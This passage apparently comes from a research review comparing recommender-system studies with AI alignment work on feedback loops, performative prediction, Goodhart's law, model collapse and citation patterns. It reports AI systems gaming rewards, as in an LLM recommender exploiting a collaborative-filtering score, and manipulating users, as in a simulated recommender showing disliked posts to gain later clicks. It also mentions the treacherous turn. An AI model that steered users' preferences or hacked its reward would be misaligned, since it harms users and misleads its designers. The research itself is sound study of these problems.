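| Matches the user's own taste | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates how much the user likes thrillers, which leads the user to watch more thrillers and fewer musicals. These stronger habits make the user easier to predict. The stable model's prediction of 75% is exactly right for a user it has already influenced. Without that influence, the user would watch 70% of thrillers.

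Ordinary retraining moves away from the optimal model. If engineers started at 0.33 and retrained on the resulting data, θ would drop to 0.27 and then approach 0.25 again. To find the optimal model, a learner has to compare the results of deploying different models. Population-based training did this in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and A/B tests do it too. A company that keeps whichever model gets the most clicks after a week of use is selecting partly for influence, even if every candidate learned only from old logs.

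Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

In the example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the error on current data by 0.007, and steering then lowers it by 0.011. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish better predictions from users who are easier to predict.

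Most of the recommender studies described earlier concern systems that settle on a stable model, if they settle at all. The simulated platform of Chaney and colleagues repeatedly fits a model to its log but never compares the consequences of using different models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to doubt it. Alignment researchers more often fear a system that finds the optimal model. The division is not strict, since the recommender research of Jiang and colleagues includes an "optimal oracle" that chooses items by how much they will raise a user's interest.

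Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where ε bounds how far the data can move for a given change in the model's parameters θ, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. One of their counterexamples amounts to a traffic app that predicts how likely a road is to be busy. If the prediction is at least 50%, all users avoid the road, and otherwise they all take it. Retraining would alternate between predictions of 0% and 100% forever.

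The strength of the influence also determines how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are close when influence is weak and the error function is well behaved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model can be far from optimal. In the film example, with μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, θ is 0.08 for the stable model and 0.25 for the optimal one. The gain from steering in this example grows with the strength of both the influence and the user's own preference, because steering works by exaggerating that preference.

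*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can check whether a model is stable with data from the model in use, but checking whether it is optimal is hard because they would have to know how people would respond to every alternative model. Large platforms are best placed to learn this because they can run many experiments. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm can steer its users towards the data it prefers only if it has enough power over them.

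The basic framework leaves out memory and the user's interests, both of which are important for recommenders. Without memory, the same model always produces the same data, whereas a user who has spent a year watching heist films may respond differently from a new user. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss extensions that add memory. The framework also ranks models by a loss that the designers choose, such as error, so neither the stable nor the optimal model is necessarily good for the user.

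### Confounding and auto-induced shift

Confounding can occur without a continuing shift. If a service trained its recommender once and never changed it, viewing patterns might soon settle, but an analyst would still mistake the effect of a film's place in the list for the user's taste. A shift can also occur without confounding, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, where random recommendations changed users' interests.

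The remedies therefore differ. Propensity weighting corrects estimates made from a distorted log, while context swapping targets the incentive to change users and does not reduce the distortion in the log.

Correcting for confounding can even make a model look worse. In the film example, a perfect correction would recover the user's own taste, θ = 0.20, and the model with that value has the highest error in the table. A company could avoid the extra error by modelling its own influence separately. But if it judges models only by how well they predict behaviour, it has little reason to find out what users would have done without that influence.

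### Accuracy, clicks and Goodhart's law

Clicks are a proxy objective in exactly the sense that alignment researchers use the term. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes recommenders that work as designed but optimize signals that diverge from what people value. The match is looser for offline accuracy. A test that rewards a grocery shop for recommending bananas is a poor measure even if no designer tries to score well on it, so Goodhart's law is not needed to explain its failure.

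El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the law by treating the measure *M* as the true goal *G* plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang then consider how the correlation between *M* and *G* among the options with the highest *M* depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors and the goal both follow bell curves, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly, so choosing by *M* keeps working for a long time. If the goal has a limited range and errors fall off exponentially, the correlation reaches zero and selecting further by *M* is useless. They call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, very large errors are even more common and the correlation becomes negative.

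For errors with such heavy tails, a suggested rough limit on how selective a designer should be is that the fraction selected should not be much smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where ρ is the overall correlation between *M* and *G*. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives a limit of 14%. A service that shows a user 10 titles out of 10,000 selects 0.1%, which would require a correlation of 0.9999995.

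These figures apply only if a recommender's errors have heavy tails, which is an empirical question. Misleading headlines suggest that some do, because a few items attract far more clicks than their quality warrants. If the errors are independent of the goal, extreme selection is "harmful" only in the sense that it gives worse results than moderate selection. On average, it still does no worse than picking at random. Results worse than random require errors that depend on the goal, for instance if the worst articles have the most misleading headlines. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can then be unlimited.

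Goodhart effects in recommendation can also come from outside the system. *CHASE* (2026) points out that alignment research on Goodhart effects mainly concerns a model that optimizes a proxy reward, whereas its own simulations keep the ranking system fixed and let outsiders change the content to rank higher. A recommender's designers may therefore face a Goodhart problem even if their system never changes.

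### Reward hacking through popular items

Recommending a popular item to everyone may be the best use of the data a system has, so popularity bias is not usually reward hacking. But engineers have begun to use the term for failures in recommenders built on language models. *MiniOneRec* (2025) describes a test in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and suggests reward hacking as the explanation. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) uses the term for systems that raise a proxy score without recommending better items. In both cases, the reward came from a separate model that scored the recommendations.

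Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in which the two fields' concepts match most closely. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* identifies which part of such a reward leads to reward hacking. The researchers first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to continue a customer's purchase history by generating the code of the next product. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The language model proposed 16 products for each history, a frozen collaborative-filtering model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring proposals more likely.

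The data came from Amazon's beauty and sports departments, with 15,750 and 19,679 test users. Li and colleagues counted how many different products ranked first for at least one user. They also measured the hit rate, the share of users whose withheld next purchase appeared in their top ten. In the beauty data, training on the scores cut the number of products ranked first from 1,317 to 837, while the hit rate fell only slightly, from 8.51% to 8.43%.

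To find the cause, they split each score into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

where $m(i)$ is product *i*'s average score over all users and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far user *u*'s score departs from that average. They estimated the averages from 4,000 purchase histories and trained separate models on each part.

| Reward | Top products, beauty | Hit rate, beauty | Top products, sports | Hit rate, sports |
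|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Product's average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus product's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

The experiment with a random reward shows that reinforcement learning does not cause the concentration by itself. The scoring model does have personal information, because it put 3,407 different products first when Li and colleagues used it to rank the beauty catalogue directly. Doubling the weight of the average left 358 top beauty products, and removing the average left 1,830. This is strong evidence that the average contributes to the concentration, but the experiments do not show how much of the original drop it explains.

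One likely reason is that the average rewards the same products for every user, so updates for different users reinforce each other. The personal part varies between users, and a small model may learn it more slowly. A common way to limit reward hacking in language models is to penalize them for moving far from their starting point. Making that penalty ten times stronger hardly helped here, as it raised the number of top beauty products only from 837 to 847.

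Subtracting the average has a cost, which a simple example shows.

| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Average | Ana, corrected | Ben, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ballet | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | +1 |

The full scores favour Heist for both users. The corrected scores favour Ballet for Ben, although Ben's own score for Heist is higher. The correction rewards what is distinctive about a user, much like the older method of dividing a user's chance of liking an item by the average user's chance. In the beauty data, the corrected scores gave a hit rate about 0.3 percentage points lower than the full scores did, a statistically significant loss.

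Whether the drop from 1,317 to 837 counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they cared only about the overall hit rate, little went wrong. But among users whose next purchase was a moderately popular product, the hit rate fell from 3.46% to 3.15% with the full score, and rose to 3.92% with the correction. The term "reward hacking" fits the sports data better, because training on the full score also reduced the overall hit rate.

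The experiment does not involve a feedback loop. The scoring model stayed frozen, nobody saw the recommendations, and the results come from past purchases. The averages also differ from popularity, which accounted for 38% of their variation in the beauty data and 67% in the sports data. The study shows that a language model can exploit the part of a collaborative-filtering score that does not depend on the user, but it did not test what would happen if the next scoring model were trained on customers' responses.

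### Similar users and similar texts

Researchers have described two kinds of lost variety in language models. Only one, *model collapse*, involves a feedback loop, in which developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on such text makes the rarest parts of the original data disappear. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the output as increasingly homogeneous and meaningless.

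Chance alone can start the process. Suppose one text in 100 uses a certain metaphor, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the next model learns only from 100 of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the metaphor. The new model would then never use it, and neither would any model trained only on its output.

This resembles what happens to a film that nobody watches and the service therefore never recommends. But the film stays in the catalogue, and a user can still find it through a friend or a random recommendation. The language model has no such catalogue, so the metaphor can return only with new data from people. *Technohybridism* makes a related distinction between a closed loop, in which a model learns directly from model output, and an open one, in which people or institutions select what persists. Recommendation is an open loop in this sense because the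 user decides what to watch, but it becomes more like a closed one as users rely more on their recommendations.

The remedies are similar too. Developers can avoid model collapse by adding synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing the real text with it, a finding that *Technohybridism* attributes to Gerstgrasser and colleagues. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of each new sample. For recommenders, the nearest equivalent to fresh real data is a record of choices that people made without the recommender's influence, or of their responses to items shown at random.

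Neither loop has to end in collapse. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) derives a boundary beyond which popularity-biased feedback makes differences between users collapse, and its experiments show that realistic settings are far from that boundary. Similarity can still rise by a smaller amount, as it did in most of the recommender simulations.

The other kind of lost variety appears without recursive training. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended requests from more than 70 language models. It reported that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the paper identified two main clusters in their answers, time as a river and time as a weaver.

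Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many rarer images, such as a glacier, also appeared. The answers were highly concentrated, but not in two clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

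Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. They instead looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Nobody can tell how unusual that extra similarity is without people's answers to the same requests.

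Recommender researchers face the same problem when they measure homogenization. Chaney and colleagues could compare their users with an ideal recommender because they had invented the users' tastes. A metaphor about time has no equivalent ideal. Similar answers from language models also don't by themselves show that users are similar, because people may edit what a model gives them, ask it for something unusual, or reject the river metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompt changes reliably made answers more varied.

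### Do recommenders present an alignment problem?

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that work on recommenders would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They based this on technical problems that the two kinds of system share. Both have to withstand manipulation, and recommenders already face constant attacks from companies and intelligence agencies. Both also have to learn what people value from language and limited feedback, and to communicate with users about their preferences.

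Vendrov and Nixon also argued that researchers could test ideas quickly on recommenders because these systems have so many users. They guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for AGI, but said they could imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether recommenders had been shown to cause much harm. One of the essay's authors agreed that the evidence was weak and added a correction in 2021. Shah also argued that anyone who mainly wants to align AGI should work on that directly. The deeper objection was that alignment is about systems that act deliberately and plan in unfamiliar situations, and recommenders do neither.

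The author replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning, and that these systems can carry out new and complex sequences of actions towards a goal and constantly meet new situations. Shah doubted this and thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before.

The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans gives some support to both sides. It learned to show users posts they disliked in order to gain clicks later, and it did the same to kinds of user that were not in its training. This behavior looks planned, but the system learned it by trial and error, so it also fits Shah's description. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering solely by what the system would have learned without any influence on users' interests. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the system acts deliberately.

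That definition covers only part of what worries alignment researchers. Vendrov and Nixon mention the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. A click predictor that cannot represent its supervisors cannot do this. Success with recommenders could therefore create false confidence, a risk Vendrov and Nixon also raised. The analogy is much stronger for harmful influence on users than for deception of developers.

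Other commenters disagreed about what an aligned recommender would be. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender did not know how to measure alignment but was certain that people preferred Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to random ones. Another, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations to spend less time there, was less sure and proposed that a recommender should at least leave its users better off than having none. A third argued that the problem was political, because the algorithms already did what their creators intended. If so, making systems follow their designers' intentions more closely would not help users whose interests differ from the company's.

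### Learning values from the people affected

Vendrov and Nixon later worked with researchers from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley, on *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which proposes ways of choosing better goals. They found that companies usually respond to problems in three steps. The companies identify a kind of content, such as misleading headlines, train a model to recognize it from examples people have labelled, and adjust the recommender to show more or less of it.

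This method has worked for several problems, but Stray and colleagues object that it is slow and that designers mainly fix what they happen to notice. Fixing one proxy can also create a worse one. If a company optimizes time spent in the app instead of clicks, it may reduce misleading headlines and increase compulsive use. They suggest four approaches, drawn from alignment research:

- **Better measures.** Designers could adapt existing surveys of well-being and agency, and agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender.
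- **Participation.** The people a system affects could help design and run it. In one food-donation service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted by ranking the options, with more points for higher places. The resulting system distributed food better, and participants considered it fairer.
- **Interactive learning.** A system could learn what users value through continuing exchanges with them, instead of inferring it from clicks or occasional surveys.
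- **Considered judgement.** A service could show users a summary of their past month, ask them to reflect on it, and learn from how satisfied they are.

The food-donation service is encouraging, but its participants shared a purpose and had a fairly small set of decisions to make. Users of a large platform may not want to take part. The Netflix engineer reported that only a small fraction of users rate anything, and that controls often fail because nobody uses them. According to Shah, a company could collect only a limited number of considered judgements and would have to predict the rest, so its model might give high scores to harmful recommendations unlike any that people had judged. People might also reject too much of what they enjoy because it seems unworthy on reflection.

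In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a larger group led by Stray, including researchers from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, looked at which values a recommender should serve. They compiled a list from earlier work and revised it after a survey and workshop with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. They did not claim that the list was universal, and the participants were experts rather than a sample of users.

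Many of the values conflict. Free expression can make other people feel unsafe, and protecting privacy can prevent a service from noticing that someone needs help. The paper asks what a service should do if a user asks for dieting videos and it can infer that the user has an eating disorder. Showing the videos respects the user's control, but refusing may protect their health. Designers could not determine which matters more by making predictions more accurate, so the paper's open problems include how different groups can define values and settle such trade-offs.

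Learning from people also does not remove the incentive to change them. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained on human feedback could do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a recommender rewarded for good monthly reviews could increase its reward by improving users' experience that month or by lowering what they expect from it.

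## Who cites whom

Two fields can arrive at similar concepts because one borrowed from the other, both borrowed from another source, or each developed them independently. Reference lists are the easiest evidence to check, and they are especially relevant to the claim that recommender researchers reached their results on feedback loops without citing alignment work.

### What recommender researchers cite

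In the table, a work counts as alignment research if it is mainly about making AI systems do what people intend. The last column shows how many of the earlier feedback-loop studies (by Chaney, Jiang, Mansoury and their colleagues) each paper cites.

| Recommender paper | Year | Works cited | Alignment works | Earlier loop studies cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | 2018 | 64 | 0 | – |
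| Jiang and colleagues | 2019 | 18 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Mansoury and colleagues | 2020 | 18 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| *The Diversity Paradox revisited* | 2026 | 56 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | 38 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Only one of these 194 entries is clearly alignment research, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Li and colleagues cite it only as the source of a stronger penalty on changing the model, which they compare with their own method. They credit *MiniOneRec*, another recommender paper, with the idea that reward hacking might explain why such rewards fail. They also cite direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on human preferences, which would count as alignment research under a looser definition.

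The zero citation counts are weaker evidence than they look, because Chaney and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Mansoury and colleagues had all finished their papers before the three alignment papers appeared. Krueger and colleagues posted the first of those, on auto-induced shift, in September 2020, and the papers on user tampering and on penalizing preference shifts came later. Only the two papers from 2026 could have cited the alignment papers, and neither cites any of them.

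Some relevant work existed by January 2017, when Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter posted *Unknowable Manipulators*, a paper on the algorithms that curate social networks. Carroll and colleagues cite it for the point that systems optimizing long-term engagement have an incentive to manipulate users. None of the five recommender papers cites it, but neither do Krueger and colleagues, so its absence is weak evidence of a divide between the fields.

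Chaney and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning needs a reward function, that constructing one is a major challenge, and that companies usually base it on clicks or revenue, whereas their own concern is users' utility. This is the problem of choosing a proxy objective, which is close to a central problem of alignment. They cite no one when they raise it, although alignment researchers had already written a good deal about it by 2018.

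### What alignment researchers cite

| Alignment paper | Year | Works cited | Chaney | Jiang | Mansoury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | 2020 | 64 | No | No | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2022 | 67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | 2023 | 38 | No | Yes | No |

Krueger and colleagues could hardly have cited Mansoury's paper, which appeared only two months before theirs. They had more time to find Chaney's paper, which had been public for almost three years, and Jiang's, which had been public for more than a year and a half.

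Krueger and colleagues' appendix discusses filter bubbles and fake news at some length but draws partly on general sources, including a Wikipedia article, the online dictionary Techopedia, and pieces from *Wired* and the BBC. This suggests that they used recommendation as a familiar example of a wider problem and did not search the recommender literature closely.

In "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift," Krueger et al. describe themselves as "far from the first" to study such shift, and one precedent they cite comes from medicine. A model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care because of the prediction, the prediction would become false. The mistake closely resembles algorithmic confounding, since in both cases earlier decisions shaped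 the data and the model treated the result as a fact about the person.

Krueger and colleagues identify a 2018 paper by Shah, Blanchet and Johari as the closest earlier work. It studies learning systems whose choices affect which users arrive later. Shah and colleagues wanted to exploit that effect, while Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep a system from exploiting it unintentionally. Krueger and colleagues therefore knew some research on feedback from users, but it came from the theory of bandits, which are algorithms that learn by trying different options.

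Carroll and colleagues cite all three loop studies in two places. In one, they use the studies to support the objection that even a short-sighted recommender can influence users harmfully. In the other, they cite them as examples of simulations with hand-built users, an approach they hoped to improve on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Jiang and colleagues to acknowledge that others had already suggested a causal structure similar to the one in their own diagram.

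The original claim therefore misses an asymmetry in the evidence. Alignment researchers also began modelling recommender loops without citing the main loop studies, but some of them were citing those studies by 2022. The two recommender papers from 2026 do not cite the alignment models. Two papers are far too few to establish a pattern, though, and neither is mainly about whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users.

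### People who work across the fields

The clearest links between the fields are people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher, co-wrote both the paper by Carroll and colleagues and *What are you optimizing for?*, in which Stray and colleagues apply ideas from alignment to recommenders. Carroll and colleagues thank Krueger, Stray and Mihaela Curmei for discussions. Curmei's 2022 paper criticized how recommender researchers model preferences.

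*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* has the widest range of authors, including Hadfield-Menell, staff of several large platforms, and Michael Ekstrand, whose research on offline evaluation appeared earlier. The paper is good evidence that people from alignment, industry and recommender research can work together, but one collaboration does not show how often they do.

Researchers from the two fields have also met at conferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans thank attendees of a workshop on responsible recommendation at RecSys 2021, the main conference on recommender systems. They also thank Micah Carroll, whose 2022 paper cites Chaney's. Kasirzadeh and Evans may well have known of Chaney's study by the time they published in 2023 and not needed to cite it.

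### Why citations are missing

Dates explain most of the early missing citations. Other explanations have to account for a missing citation within recommender research. Jiang and colleagues do not cite Chaney's paper, although it had been public for 15 months when they presented theirs and both papers use the phrase "feedback loop" prominently. Researchers sometimes miss or choose to leave out closely related work in their own field, so missing citations between fields need a special explanation only if they are more common than those within fields.

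Differences in vocabulary probably make it harder for researchers in each field to find the other's papers. Mansoury and colleagues list "feedback loop" and "popularity bias amplification" among their keywords, while Kasirzadeh and Evans list "AI safety" and "value alignment". The only subject on both lists is recommender systems, and a search for that would return thousands of papers. Someone who searched for "feedback loop" could easily miss papers on "auto-induced distributional shift", and vice versa.

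Conferences may also influence who cites whom. Chaney and colleagues presented at RecSys, Mansoury and colleagues at a conference on information and knowledge management, and Carroll and colleagues at a general machine-learning conference. Jiang and colleagues presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society, where Kasirzadeh and Evans presented four years later. Of the three loop studies, Kasirzadeh and Evans cite only Jiang's, perhaps because of the shared conference, but the study's closer resemblance to their own model is at least as good an explanation.

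Different standards of evidence are a less convincing explanation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* criticizes earlier simulations for relying on ratings, leaving out retraining and testing only a few algorithms. This might be why it does not cite the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, who call their simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". But it does cite Chaney and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, whose users and items were also invented.

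Relevance is probably more important. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* examines how evenly people's purchases and listening are spread, and a simulation of whether a learner pursues a hidden incentive has little bearing on that. Li's omissions are harder to explain this way, because the paper is about a system exploiting its reward. But its experiment involves no feedback loop, which may be why it cites none of the feedback-loop studies from either field.

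Space also limits what authors cite. Mansoury and colleagues had four pages in the conference proceedings and cited 18 works. The absence of alignment research from such a short list means less than its absence from a list of 64.

### Shared sources

Two papers that never cite each other can still draw on the same earlier work. Jiang and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues have four sources in common:

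- Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble*
- the MovieLens study by Nguyen and colleagues
- a study of political news on Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic
- a study of online news reading by Flaxman, Goel and Rao

The most important source here is the MovieLens study, which found that recommendations became slightly narrower over time. Jiang and colleagues say it raised the question of whether users' interests naturally tend to degenerate, and they present their theory as a step towards an answer. Krueger and colleagues cite the same finding as background for their news simulation. The two groups' interest in narrowing is therefore not fully independent, even if neither knew of the other's model.

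The Jaccard index, used earlier to compare what two users consume, can also compare reference lists. Jiang's and Krueger's lists contain 78 different works and share four, for an index of 0.05. Chaney's and Krueger's share only one, a 2010 paper on choosing news articles with bandits, for an index of 0.01. Chaney's and Jiang's share none. By this measure, Jiang's recommender paper is closer to Krueger's alignment paper than to Chaney's recommender paper, so a paper's field does not predict very well which papers it shares references with.

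Papers that cite the same source can draw different points from it. Jiang and colleagues cite the Facebook study to say that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers, while Krueger and colleagues cite it to say that the algorithm's effect was almost as large as the effect of who a person's friends were. Both statements can be true, since they compare the algorithm with different things, but they support quite different attitudes to recommenders.

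Both fields also draw on economics. Carroll and colleagues based the way their simulated users' preferences change on an economic theory of how people choose what to want. Chaney and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* all cite Fleder and Hosanagar's paper in a management journal, which models how recommendations concentrate sales.

### Why missing citations do not prove independence

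Ideas also spread through talks, colleagues and reviewers, and reference lists show little of this. Jiang and four co-authors all worked at DeepMind, and Krueger and Leike began their paper while they were there. No one is named in both papers' acknowledgements, but Krueger and colleagues thank DeepMind's whole safety team for feedback without listing its members, so the two groups may have had contacts that neither paper mentions.

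The models are better evidence that the groups worked separately. Both simulations let a user's interest grow with exposure, but by different rules and for different reasons. Krueger and colleagues base their rule on the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. In their simulation, interest in a topic rises whenever the system puts it at the top. Jiang and colleagues make interest depend on whether the user clicks, and it can fall as well as rise. If one group had copied the other, the rules would probably have more in common.

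A citation does not prove influence or even careful reading. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* credits a 2020 paper by Mansoury and colleagues with formalizing how exposure shapes users' preferences. The cited title differs from that of the paper discussed here, but the authors, year and conference match, so they are probably the same paper. If so, the description is wrong, because Mansoury and colleagues state that only the system's record of users' preferences changed in their simulation.

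The case for independent discovery is strongest for the earliest recommender papers. Chaney and colleagues posted their simulation in 2017, building on a model by Schmit and Riquelme and on earlier recommender research. They can't have taken their results from alignment papers written later. General discussion of AI's side effects may have influenced them, but nothing in the paper suggests it.

### A citation study that could test the claim

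Roytburg and a co-author (2025) studied co-authorship, rather than citations, in 6,442 AI safety and AI ethics papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. They did not measure collaboration between recommender research and alignment. The 83.1% figure should also be compared with the share expected if authors teamed up at random, which depends on the relative sizes of the fields. If two fields had equal numbers of authors, half of the collaborations would stay within a field. If one field had nine-tenths of the authors, 82% would (0.9² + 0.1²).

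A better test would start with every recommender paper on feedback loops published since about 2022, when the first alignment papers on the subject had been available for more than a year. For each one, researchers would list earlier papers from both fields that address the same mechanism, and calculate what share of each field's papers it cites. The rate for recommender papers would be the baseline, because it shows how often authors miss or omit relevant work from their own field.

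The two 2026 papers illustrate the calculation. Each could have cited three recommender loop studies and three alignment papers, for a combined six possible citations to each group. Together they cited the recommender studies three times and the alignment papers not at all. All three citations come from *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, so the apparent difference reflects one paper's reference list. A study would need perhaps hundreds of papers, matched by topic, since a paper about sales has less reason to cite work on manipulation.

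Software could not do all of this reliably. A search of Li's reference list for titles containing "align" finds three works, one of them about making a recommender less biased towards popular items. The search misses the paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the only clear case of alignment research in the list. People would have to read and classify the papers, preferably two people working separately so that others could see how often they disagreed.

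Matching references is also error-prone. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites Jiang's paper with the wrong conference and page numbers, and seems to list Mansoury's paper twice under different titles. Krueger and colleagues list the study of online news with two authors and the year 2015, while Jiang and colleagues list it with three authors and the year 2016. A program that required an exact match would miss one of the four sources these papers share.

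The researchers would also need to record why each paper cites another, because a simple count would treat all citations alike. Carroll uses the loop studies as evidence against short-sighted recommenders, which shows much more engagement than Li's citation of Gao and colleagues for a comparison method.

Even a very good citation study would measure only acknowledged contact. To test for independent discovery, historians would have to compare early drafts and talks, and ask the authors what they had read and whom they had spoken to. If two models shared an odd assumption or the same mistake, that would point to borrowing even if neither paper cited the other. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence than interviews, because memories fade and people tend to remember their own ideas as original.
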